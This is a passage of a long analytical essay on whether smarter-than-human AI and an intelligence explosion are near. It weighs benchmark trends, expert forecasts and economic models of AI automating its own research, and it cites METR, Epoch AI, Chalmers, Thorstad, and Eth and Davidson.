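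METR's scale also can't include tasks that no human could do, because it measures a task by how long humans take to do it. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of living as a dog. If it wouldn't, extra time can't always make up for lower intelligence. A system with a horizon of a year might then be no smarter than the professionals METR hired.

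### An index, a mathematics test and a set of puzzles

The research institute Epoch AI combines results from many tests, adjusted for their difficulty, into one score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch found that the pace increased in 2024, to about 15 points a year. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports that about five points have corresponded to one doubling of the 80% time horizon, so 15 points a year would mean a doubling every four months. The two measures agree, but because both depend on similar kinds of test, their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems.

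In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) objects that no measure of AI ability has proper units. A rise of one degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on a thermometer, but nobody has shown that a one-point rise on an AI test is always the same amount of improvement. He accepts that scores can usually rank systems, but denies that they show how much better one system is than another, which is what claims about acceleration require. Time horizons do somewhat better because an hour is a real unit. But the step from one-hour to two-hour tasks may take more or less added intelligence than the step from 100 hours to 200.

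FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems written for Epoch. When Epoch launched it in July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of the 50 problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The two scores come from different versions of the test, because Epoch found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and issued a corrected set in June 2026, with 43 problems in Tier 4. The errors can't explain most of the rise, because even if two-fifths of the original problems were impossible, the early systems also failed nearly all the others.

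The commentator Zvi reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge have proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. Their proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and Anthropic has used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. If the proof holds up, a machine working with a person has done something no person had managed alone, which would be an example of Chalmers's narrower claim about particular capacities.

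The ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-3 test puts an AI system into unfamiliar, game-like environments without instructions, and the system has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the environments. When the test came out in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.5%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with a standard harness (the software around the model that controls what it sees and remembers) and 99.9% with a harness that had memory-management features designed by OpenAI. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) treats the lower score as the one to compare with other systems.

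Both figures are useful. A measure of what machines can do should include the harness, just as we let a mathematician use paper. But anyone extending a trend has to keep the harness fixed, or improvements to the harness will look like improvements to the model.

### Work that a computer can't mark

All these tests have answers that a computer can check. AI companies now train their systems partly by reinforcement learning, in which the system attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works best when a program can check the result quickly and easily, as in much of coding and mathematics. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* examined four measures and found that progress had accelerated on three, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It cautioned that progress on tasks that are harder to check may not have sped up in the same way.

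METR's November update included some work of that kind, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarizes the results. METR asked AI systems to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. AI systems also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised by the results.

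Earlier in the year, METR had tried comparing costs instead of times. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that humans in the contest spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Six AI systems, each with up to $10,000 to spend, started from an already highly optimized version. The best two gained about 1% and 1.5%, while GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the AI systems' ideas were usable in principle, but that many weren't very original.

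The tests also provide little evidence about physical skill. In this debate, human-level AI means AI that matches people at intellectual tasks, so a machine could qualify without being able to make a bed. But a machine that can't do laboratory work or build a chip factory needs people to do these things for it.

Even within intellectual work, AI ability is uneven. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) call current systems "jagged" because they perform at expert level on many challenging tasks but fail at others that most people find simple. METR expects that time horizons would vary by several powers of ten across every kind of economically valuable work. A new system can improve in one way and get worse in another. Zvi writes in *AI #197* that GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to GPT-6 Astra, is more intelligent but less useful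 in many ways, and that he mostly still uses an older rival.

### How well do systems do at real research?

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how well their systems perform in everyday research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, the company's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) went from completing 23% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours to completing 46%. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied greatly with the kind of work, as agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models.

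Naam argues that data like these discredit the famous charts. He calculates that agents can handle real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google with an 80% success rate. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests. The task lengths predicted from Epoch's index and METR's horizons are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google.

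Part of this gap arises because METR measures the time of professionals who are new to the project, as a new hire would be, whereas OpenAI measures the time of researchers who already know it. Naam grants that an expert in the field may be up to ten times faster, which would leave a factor of three or four to explain. The gap also looks smaller at a 50% success rate. OpenAI's agents complete nearly half of tasks that take its researchers two to four hours, and METR's newest horizon is about a working week, so the difference is roughly ten to twenty times. Familiarity with the work could account for much of that.

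The extrapolation depends on whether real work follows the same trend as the tests, only further back. If it does, a factor of 33 is about five doublings, or a delay of 20 months at the recent pace. METR has found similar exponential trends in other domains, at different levels, which supports this reading. But Naam reports that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the charts predict, so the delay is getting longer. A few months of data from one company can't settle the question, particularly if researchers give their agents harder work as the agents improve. Still, this is the best evidence so far against taking the charts at face value.

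### Marcus and LeCun

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, wrote *Misplaced panic over AI progress* after METR published its figure for Mythos. His main complaint was that the chart requires only a 50% success rate, when these systems' main problem is unreliability. A higher threshold can give a much shorter horizon. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that system a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. If we put these two values into METR's formula, the 95% horizon is about two minutes.

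METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, so it expects horizons at higher success rates to do the same, though it would need many more short tasks to measure them. If that is right, AI will become reliable at tasks of a given length, but later than the 50% horizon suggests. Reliability also matters more in some jobs than in others. A pilot has to land safely almost every time, but a mathematician who proves half the theorems they attempt is exceptional, because other people can check the proofs.

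Marcus also pointed out that METR tests software work, not general intelligence. He doubted that Mythos could watch a new two-hour film and discuss its plot sensibly. Witkin goes further in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that the chart is almost no evidence about whether machines will replace knowledge workers. He objects that the sample of human testers is small and biased, and that the tasks are unrealistic because they involve no other agents to cooperate or compete with and rarely penalize mistakes. METR acknowledges that its tasks are "cleaner" than real work and that systems do worse on messy ones. These criticisms are strong reasons not to read a 16-hour horizon as the ability to do any 16-hour job, but weaker reasons to doubt the trend, since the tasks were just as artificial when systems could do only the shortest of them.

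Finally, Marcus attributes much of the recent progress to symbolic tools, such as programs that run and check code, and not to larger neural networks. This distinction matters much less for the singularity than for an investor deciding whether to pay for a larger network, because the singularity doesn't depend on which part of a machine makes it smarter.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence (Alliancy, *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*, 2026). He has long argued that text contains too little information about the physical world. In 2024 he estimated that a four-year-old had taken in about fifty times as much data through the eyes as the largest language models had from text. He has also argued that errors must accumulate in a system that writes one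 word at a time. If each word has a chance *e* of being wrong, an answer of *n* words stays right with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which approaches zero as *n* grows.

The formula assumes that errors are independent and that nothing corrects them. Today's systems can run their code, read the error message and try again, and they could hardly have gone from tasks of minutes to tasks of days if their mistakes went uncorrected. LeCun's point about the physical world is harder to answer, because the tests described here would mostly fail to detect the weakness. But it applies only to one way of building AI. LeCun works on systems that learn from video and other sensory data, and he expects machines to surpass people eventually. If he is right, language models will level off below human ability and another design will surpass it later.

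### Dated predictions

Good expected his ultraintelligent machine by 2000 and was wrong. Yudkowsky's predicted date of 2021 has also passed, though he had withdrawn the prediction long before. Kurzweil's date for human-level AI, 2029, is three years away. Vinge's range, 2005 to 2030, has about four years left.

Vinge gave exact years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like his for thirty years. He based his range on the growth of computer hardware. Most participants at a 1992 workshop thought that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years, but a minority thought the largest computers of the time might have only one ten-billionth of the brain's computing power. Vinge wrote that if the minority were right, hardware would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because people couldn't automate the design work needed to improve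 it. The speed of single processors did stall at about that time, but manufacturers used more processors in parallel, and total computing power continued to grow.

The failed predictions show that the date when someone will find the right methods can't be predicted from hardware trends. They also give some reason to distrust enthusiasts' dates. But missing a predicted date doesn't show that such machines will never be built.

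More recently, experts have instead underestimated AI progress. *We are in a new paradigm of AI progress* reports that when Epoch launched FrontierMath in late 2024, the best systems solved about 2% of its problems. The mathematician Terence Tao expected the hardest problems to resist AI "for several years at least". A little over a month later, OpenAI claimed 25% for its o3 system, and within two years GPT-6 Astra had solved nearly all of Tier 4, a harder level that Epoch had added.

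The dates enthusiasts set for machines that could do everything a person can were too early, while experts expected machines to take longer to pass particular tests than they did. Both mistakes would happen if a test always captured less of human intelligence than its designers hoped. The recent surprises are therefore a reason to expect machines to pass the next test quickly, and to be slower to conclude that passing it shows general intelligence.

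### Current forecasts

In November 2026 several forecasters moved their dates much closer. METR had just spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic from the inside and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, METR found that Anthropic's models had gained about 15 points a year on the company's own index before October 2025 and about 29 a year since, which is 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI's help with the research explained most of the increase.

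*Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) reports METR's own doubts about the result. The index consists of easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

This report persuaded the AI Futures Project. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, its most bullish forecaster, had given a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. Twelve weeks later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all thought one would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance for 2027 somewhat below 50%. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community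 is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as saying that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. She also said the debate urgently needs more and better evidence.

Other groups give much later dates, including the forecasting website Metaculus, in its July 2026 list of questions, and AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

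| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | A company would rather have only AI researchers than only the world's best human ones | Likely in 2027 |
| Metaculus, weaker question | One system passes several tests, including a conversation test and a video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, stronger question | One system passes harder tests, including assembling a model car | October 2032 |
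| AI Impacts | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

Much of the disagreement arises because the forecasts predict different events. A machine could replace AI researchers years before it could do everything a good lawyer or therapist does, and only one of these forecasts requires it to assemble a model car. Wording alone can move a date by decades. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, researchers gave even odds that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. Although an occupation is presumably made up of tasks, those asked when every occupation could be automated gave even odds by 2116.

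The median expert gave an 80% chance that the event would happen before 2100, and 2050 is the middle date only if it does. That works out at roughly a 40% chance by 2050.

Different definitions can't explain the whole disagreement. Lifland and colleagues extrapolate from recent trends in AI research, whereas the institute's experts had to consider every non-physical profession, including many where progress is hard to measure. The experts also answered before GPT-6 Astra and the METR report, and the institute says recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The other forecast moved from even odds before 2029 to "likely in 2027" in three months, largely because of one heavily redacted report, and could easily move back.

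None of the events in the table quite matches Chalmers's smarter-than-human AI. The superhuman AI researcher comes closest, but only within a single field.

### What could bend the trend

AI systems have improved partly because companies have trained them with more chips, electricity and data, and none of these can keep growing at the recent rate forever.

Money may run short first. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026), the four companies planned to raise their capital spending by 77% this year, from $410 billion to $725 billion. Four more years of growth at that rate would bring it to about $7 trillion in 2030, more than a fifth of the current output of the United States economy. Investors would need to see enormous returns long before then.

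Supplying electricity to AI data centres takes time. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that OpenAI's Stargate project should exceed 9 gigawatts of capacity by 2029, but only 0.3 gigawatts were operating in April 2026. The largest AI data centre in Epoch's September ranking, Colossus 2, draws about 946 megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Chip supply is still growing fast. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, sold $89 billion of data-centre products in the quarter to July 2026, and Fortune reported that its total revenue had more than doubled in a year.

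Data is another kind of limit, because AI companies have increased their use of text much faster than people write new text. Reinforcement learning partly avoids the shortage, since a system can generate its own practice in any field where a program can check the answers. This helps least with work that depends on judgement, where systems are already weakest, so a shortage of data would probably make their abilities more uneven before it stopped them improving.

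Reinforcement learning may also have given progress a temporary boost. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that the pace will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of computing spending. A company can increase a small part of its computing budget tenfold in a year, but not the whole budget. METR's November results show no slowdown so far.

In its report on Anthropic, METR wrote that it had seen no evidence of major limits in computation, data or algorithms that would stop progress in the next 12 months. Infobae adds that METR changed its mind about these limits several times during the study and had little confidence in the conclusion. METR was more confident that faster growth in computation had not caused the recent acceleration. But the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam cites, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears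 to explain much of it. If they are right, progress should slow when spending stops growing so fast. It could continue after that if METR is right, because better methods would then explain more of the acceleration.

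## Would smarter machines go on to build still smarter ones?

AI companies can't keep raising their spending at the present rate, but if AI systems take over the work of improving AI, progress needn't slow when spending does. I. J. Good thought that once a machine could do this work better than people, an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Chalmers's third premise, that smarter-than-human AI will soon lead to superintelligence, rests on this reasoning. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the AI researcher Toby Walsh rejected this reasoning. He predicted superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years but no runaway growth afterwards.

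### Good's argument, one generation at a time

Chalmers restated Good's reasoning as an induction, in which each member of a series guarantees the next. Call the first machine smarter than any human AI₁ and its creator AI₀, and let δ be the ratio of their intelligence. The argument then runs:

1. If there is smarter-than-human AI, there is an AI₁.
2. Each machine in the series will, absent defeaters, create another that is at least δ times as intelligent as itself.
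3. If the series continues without end, it will reach superintelligence.
4. Therefore, if there is smarter-than-human AI, there will be superintelligence, absent defeaters.

The first premise is true by definition. The third holds if superintelligence means some fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as a hundredfold, because repeated multiplication by δ will eventually exceed that multiple. The second depends on the proportionality thesis. If AI₁ is 10% more intelligent than its creator, and design ability rises in proportion, then the best machine AI₁ can design is 10% more intelligent than the best its creator could design. The creator's best was AI₁ itself, so AI₂ will be 10% more intelligent than AI₁, and so on.

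With steady gains of 10%, intelligence reaches 1.1ⁿ times its starting level after *n* generations and passes a hundredfold at the 49th. But suppose each gain is only half as large as the last:

1.10 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × … ≈ 1.21

The machines then level off at about 21% above the starting level, however many generations follow. If the gains shrink more slowly, from 10% to a half of 10%, then a third of 10%, and so on, the machines' improvement has no upper limit, but a hundredfold increase takes about 6 × 10¹⁹ generations. An explosion therefore requires gains that stay nearly steady for a long time.

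McDermott objected that a series of shrinking gains approaches a limit. Chalmers answered that his definitions exclude such a series, since every step must be at least as large as δ. That is correct, but it leaves open whether machines could take steps that large. Chalmers himself had called diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to a singularity. But his argument needs the proportionality thesis to hold for only one kind of machine, and at 10% a generation it would have to hold only 49 times. The series could also start below human level, with a system that was worse than people at most things but good at improving itself.

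A teacher who heard Chalmers speak at Berkeley offered a parody of Good's argument. If we trained a superteacher, better at teaching than any existing teacher, the superteacher could train even better teachers, since teaching teachers is part of teaching, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Hardly anyone would expect this. A teacher who is 10% better doesn't reliably produce pupils who teach 10% better, and a pupil's brain can absorb only so much. Chalmers thought a defender of Good's argument could say that designing AI is different in these respects. A designer can give a machine more memory or a new architecture, which no teacher can do for a pupil, but this shows only that AI design avoids the limit on what a pupil's brain can absorb.

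Chalmers gave only brief positive evidence for the proportionality thesis. He observed that a fairly small difference in design ability, such as the one between Turing and an average person, can make the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance. Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this is a single example from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that the example confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer, and that Turing's machines couldn't design anything. These objections seem right, and although they don't refute the thesis, they leave it with very little support. None of the 26 commentaries on Chalmers's article concentrated on the thesis, which disappointed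 him because he thought the prospects for a full singularity might largely depend on it.

### What speed adds

In a speed explosion, the designers run on the computers they design, so each design cycle takes half as long as the last. If the first cycle takes two years, all of them fit into four years. Chalmers credits the argument to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, who published it in 1985. A speed explosion and an intelligence explosion could each happen without the other.

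If each generation of machines were twice as fast and 10% more intelligent than the one before, a hundredfold gain in intelligence would take 49 generations and less than four years. The last 39 generations would take less than a day and a half in total.

This assumes that only thinking takes time. If each generation of chips also takes three months to manufacture, however fast its designers think, the 49 generations take a little over 16 years. That would still be remarkable, but the later generations would arrive about every three months instead of coming faster and faster.

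Walsh rejects the idea that speed produces intelligence. Adapting Vinge's example, he says that a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess. Human intelligence also depends on years of experience and training, and it isn't clear that faster processing can replace them. This objection works well against the claim that faster chips will lead to intelligent machines, but it has less force against Good, whose argument starts with a machine that can already design machines. A competent researcher who thought ten times faster would get more research done, at least until they had to wait for an experiment.

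### When software improves software

The proportionality thesis is hard to test because intelligence has no unit of measurement. Economists avoid the problem by asking how much research each improvement takes, and how much research the improved machines can then do.

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) apply this approach to AI systems that can do every task in AI research. They suppose that the amount of hardware stays fixed, so all progress comes from better software, which includes algorithms, training methods and data. If progress kept accelerating under these conditions, they would call it a software intelligence explosion.

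They begin with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough ideas to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same computers can run two such researchers. If the next doubling needs six papers and the one after that needs 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down. If the next two doublings instead need 3 and 4.5 papers, they take 1.5 months and a little over one month. If this pattern continues, the total time never exceeds eight months, however many doublings follow.

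Ideas get harder to find in both cases. In the first, progress slows because each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, while the number of researchers only doubles.

Eth and Davidson summarize the balance in one number, *r*, which is how many times software doubles when the cumulative amount of research doubles. For software to double once, cumulative research must grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before. Twice as many researchers do this work, so the time it takes changes by a factor of

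2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

This is less than 1 when *r* is greater than 1, so progress accelerates. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes a month.

| *r* | Each doubling takes | Ten doublings (a thousandfold gain) | Twenty doublings (a millionfold gain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long as the last | 6 months | 8 months |
| 1 | as long as the last | 10 months | 20 months |
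| 0.8 | 1.19 times as long as the last | 25 months | nearly 14 years |

If *r* stayed at 1.2, the formula would give infinitely many doublings in just over nine months, which is physically impossible. Software can make a given computer only so capable, so *r* must eventually fall to zero. Eth and Davidson see no reason why this limit should be only slightly above the level of the first systems that can automate AI research. Training those systems will probably have taken far more computation than a human brain uses in growing up, which suggests that their software will still be inefficient.

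The table also shows that an explosion and a slowdown would look much alike at first and differ enormously only later. Even with *r* at 0.8, the first year brings six doublings, a 64-fold improvement. A society worried about sudden change would therefore have reason to care about *r* = 0.8 as well as *r* = 1.2.

### Estimating the returns to research

Researchers can estimate *r* by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the number of people working on it has grown. Eth and Davidson collected estimates, mostly from Epoch AI, for several fields.

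| Field | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a standard method of optimization) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 (90% range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Data efficiency of reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The last figure is very rough. The typical kind of algorithm improved by 28% a year on large problems while the American programming workforce grew by about 7%, and dividing the first rate by the second gives 4.

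Eth and Davidson then raised their estimate, because these studies measure efficiency and mostly miss both new abilities and the improvements that developers make after training. They thought each omission might justify up to a doubling, which gave a range of about 1 to 4. They then lowered the range to about 0.5 to 2 to allow for fixed hardware. This final range allows for either an explosion or a slowdown, and it depends on adjustments that nobody has measured. They concluded that an explosion was "at least decently likely" under their assumptions, but that nobody could be confident either way.

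A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, reaches a similar view of the data. It finds the evidence for increasing returns suggestive but highly uncertain, and the models misspecified. One reason for doubt is that the number of researchers is a poor measure of research. Another is that computing power grew rapidly throughout the period, so some of the progress these estimates attribute to people may have come from more chips.

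### Waiting for experiments

AI researchers use computing power to test their ideas as well as to train finished systems. A million automated researchers sharing today's computers might be unable to test most of their ideas.

Eth and Davidson offer several replies. More efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same computers can run more of them. Researchers can also use small experiments to predict the results of large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from systems trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Automated researchers could check designs for mistakes beforehand, stop unpromising experiments early and analyse each result more thoroughly than people have time to.

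They also give a reason their historical estimates could be too high. In the past, each increase in computing power let researchers look for methods that worked only at the new scale, where nobody had yet found the easy improvements. With fixed hardware, researchers would have no new scales to explore.

Training also takes time. The best systems have taken months to train, and a new generation can't start work until its training ends. Developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If training became 30 times more efficient, they could finish in a third of the time and still put ten times as much effective computation into the new system. Eth and Davidson therefore expect training time to delay an explosion, but they acknowledge that it could prevent one if every route to progress needed long training runs.

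Thorstad illustrates the general problem with a computer program. If nine-tenths of its running time can shrink to nothing and the rest can't shrink at all, the program becomes only ten times faster. An explosion requires every important step to become faster, and digging up minerals, building factories and generating power are unlikely to suddenly become thousands of times faster. Eth and Davidson avoid most of this problem by considering only software. But the objection still applies to the slowest part of software research, and nobody yet knows how much machines could speed that up.

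### Do ideas get harder to find too quickly?

Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that machines may reach roughly human intelligence, but he disputes that their intelligence would then grow fast enough for an explosion. If intelligence grew by 2% a year, a thousandfold increase would take almost 350 years. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad argues that such extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, and that a period of fast growth isn't enough. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a similar curve to the growth of world population and found that it would become infinite by 2026. Population growth slowed instead, and current projections have the population levelling off at around 11 billion.

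He then argues that good ideas become harder to find, just as fish in a pond become harder to catch once the easy ones are gone. In the 1950s, drug companies won US approval for more than 40 drugs per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s, the figure was below one. Chip research shows the same pattern. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but research productivity fell by a factor of 18, and the industry kept up the pace only by spending vastly more. Thorstad says the difficulty lies in the problems themselves, so it will remain when machines do the research.

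But this example also shows that ideas can get harder to find without *r* falling below 1. Research productivity fell by a factor of 18, so to keep progress steady the industry must have increased its research effort by about the same factor, which is a little over four doublings. In those 43 years the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, or about five times for each doubling of effort, so *r* was about 5. Eth and Davidson report estimates of about 5 for graphics chips and 7 for computing hardware generally, which may be somewhat too high. If twice as many transistors could do twice as much chip research, and nobody had to wait for factories, the loop would have accelerated strongly.

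The transistors couldn't do this. Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing resources behind it, which helps to explain why. The best chip had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil reservoir modelling, exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear improvement in performance. If the same is true of research ability, even *r* = 5 for transistors wouldn't produce an explosion.

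Much depends on the choice of scale, because the same growth in intelligence can look exponential on one scale and linear on another, as Walsh and Chalmers both note. In chess, for example, each gain of 400 rating points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in rating is exponential growth in the odds. Thorstad invited his opponents to find a plausible measure on which performance had grown exponentially, and METR's time horizons have since provided one. But they don't settle whether smarter machines would go on to build still smarter ones, because the computing power that companies used was also growing exponentially.

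Eth and Davidson avoid having to choose a scale for measuring software by counting an improvement as a doubling if it helps as much as running twice as many copies. Thorstad's worry remains in another form, however, because twice as many researchers may not make discoveries twice as fast. They may duplicate each other's work or all wait for the same computers. The argument for an explosion is strongest if additional thinking continues to help AI research, and weakest if the research mostly consists of trying things and seeing what works.

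### Being intelligent and improving intelligence

Walsh thinks one of the strongest arguments against the singularity is that people confuse being good at a task with being able to get better at it. By 2016 neural networks had become much better at recognizing speech and objects, but this had done nothing to improve their learning algorithms, which people had improved slowly and with difficulty. Similarly, most people find it much easier to get better at a particular task than at learning in general, and average performance on IQ tests rose only slowly over the last century.

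The comparison with humans is weaker than it looks because people can't inspect or rewire their own brains at will, whereas a program can read another program's code, change it, and train the new version to see whether it works. Developers can also train an AI system to improve learning algorithms, as they can for any other task. Walsh is right that skill at other tasks doesn't guarantee skill at this one, but AI research involves a lot of programming and mathematics, the two fields in which AI has improved most.

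He also doubts that human intelligence marks a special threshold. It is one point, or a range of points, on a spectrum that runs from cockroaches through mice to people, and he thinks it would be a strange coincidence if runaway growth began just there. He considers it circular to say that humans are special because they can design machines intelligent enough to start an explosion, since that is what the argument is supposed to prove. Eth and Davidson's argument doesn't depend on human intelligence being special. Their threshold is the point at which machines can do all AI research, which is near human level only because humans do that research now.

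Walsh's remaining arguments are about limits. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, described a "complexity brake", in which each advance in understanding a natural system requires more specialized knowledge and more complicated theories. Some problems are also so hard that exponentially faster computers barely help, and others no computer can solve at all. These limits apply to any superintelligence, but they would prevent an intelligence explosion only if improving AI were one of these hard or unsolvable problems. Walsh acknowledges that AI mostly relies on approximate methods that work well enough in practice.

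### How much AI research does AI do?

AI companies now publish figures on how much AI contributes to its own development. Anthropic says that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (2026). Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern" by its own measurements, by which it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) adds that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight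 hours.

AI can do a rising share of research without making it much faster. If AI did 26% of the work instantly, people would still have to do the other 74%, so research would go only 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. A share of 50% would make research twice as fast, 90% ten times, and 99% a hundred times. On this simple model, most of the acceleration comes at the end, when only a few kinds of work are left to people. A small effect so far is therefore weak evidence that the effect will stay small, though it is equally possible that the last few kinds of work will be hard to automate for a long time.

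Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave AI agents each paper's central research question. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents couldn't look up the answers. They had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power, and the papers' original authors judged the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either question. Two papers are a very small sample, and companies have released stronger systems since July. Even so, this result is more informative about the part of research that is hardest to automate than the companies' percentages are, and outsiders designed and judged the test.

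The independent evidence on speed is mixed. METR guessed that AI's help with research explained most of Anthropic's recent acceleration, whereas Naam found OpenAI's agents improving more slowly at real tasks than expected from the charts. Scores on easily checked tasks could rise faster even if open-ended research changes little.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models how a feedback loop could affect "narrow" capabilities, such as optimizing code against a benchmark, differently from "broad" ones that matter in the wider economy. AI might improve rapidly at the first without improving much at the second. It might even improve at some kinds of AI research and not at others, which would interrupt the loop.

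Their basic model has two paths by which better algorithms affect later research. On the first path, existing discoveries make the next ones easier or harder to find. On the second, better algorithms produce more capable AI, which helps to find further algorithms. They measure each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows a 1% change in another. Let *A* be the efficiency of algorithms, *C* the capability of AI, and *D* the amount of new improvement made per year. Progress sustains its own acceleration, with people and computing power held constant, if

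ε(*D*, *A*) + ε(*D*, *C*) × ε(*C*, *A*) > 1

where ε(*D*, *A*) is the percentage change in *D* when *A* rises by 1%, and so on. The two terms correspond to the two paths. Studies of past software progress put the first below 1, so a constant number of human researchers working alone would make slower and slower progress. The loop through AI has to make up the difference. If the first term were 0.6, for example, the product in the second would have to exceed 0.4. Any bottleneck that makes AI less useful to researchers, such as a shortage of computers for experiments or a lack of good judgement about which ideas to pursue, lowers ε(*D*, *C*).

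Cunningham and colleagues then made a rough estimate using Epoch's index of AI capabilities. By their calculation, the loop sustains acceleration if each one-point rise in the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest that the gain per point has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. The index has recently risen about 15 points a year, a pace at which productivity would grow roughly eightfold a year with gains of 15% per point and about 3.6-fold with gains of 9%. They conclude that feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration but appear to be getting stronger.

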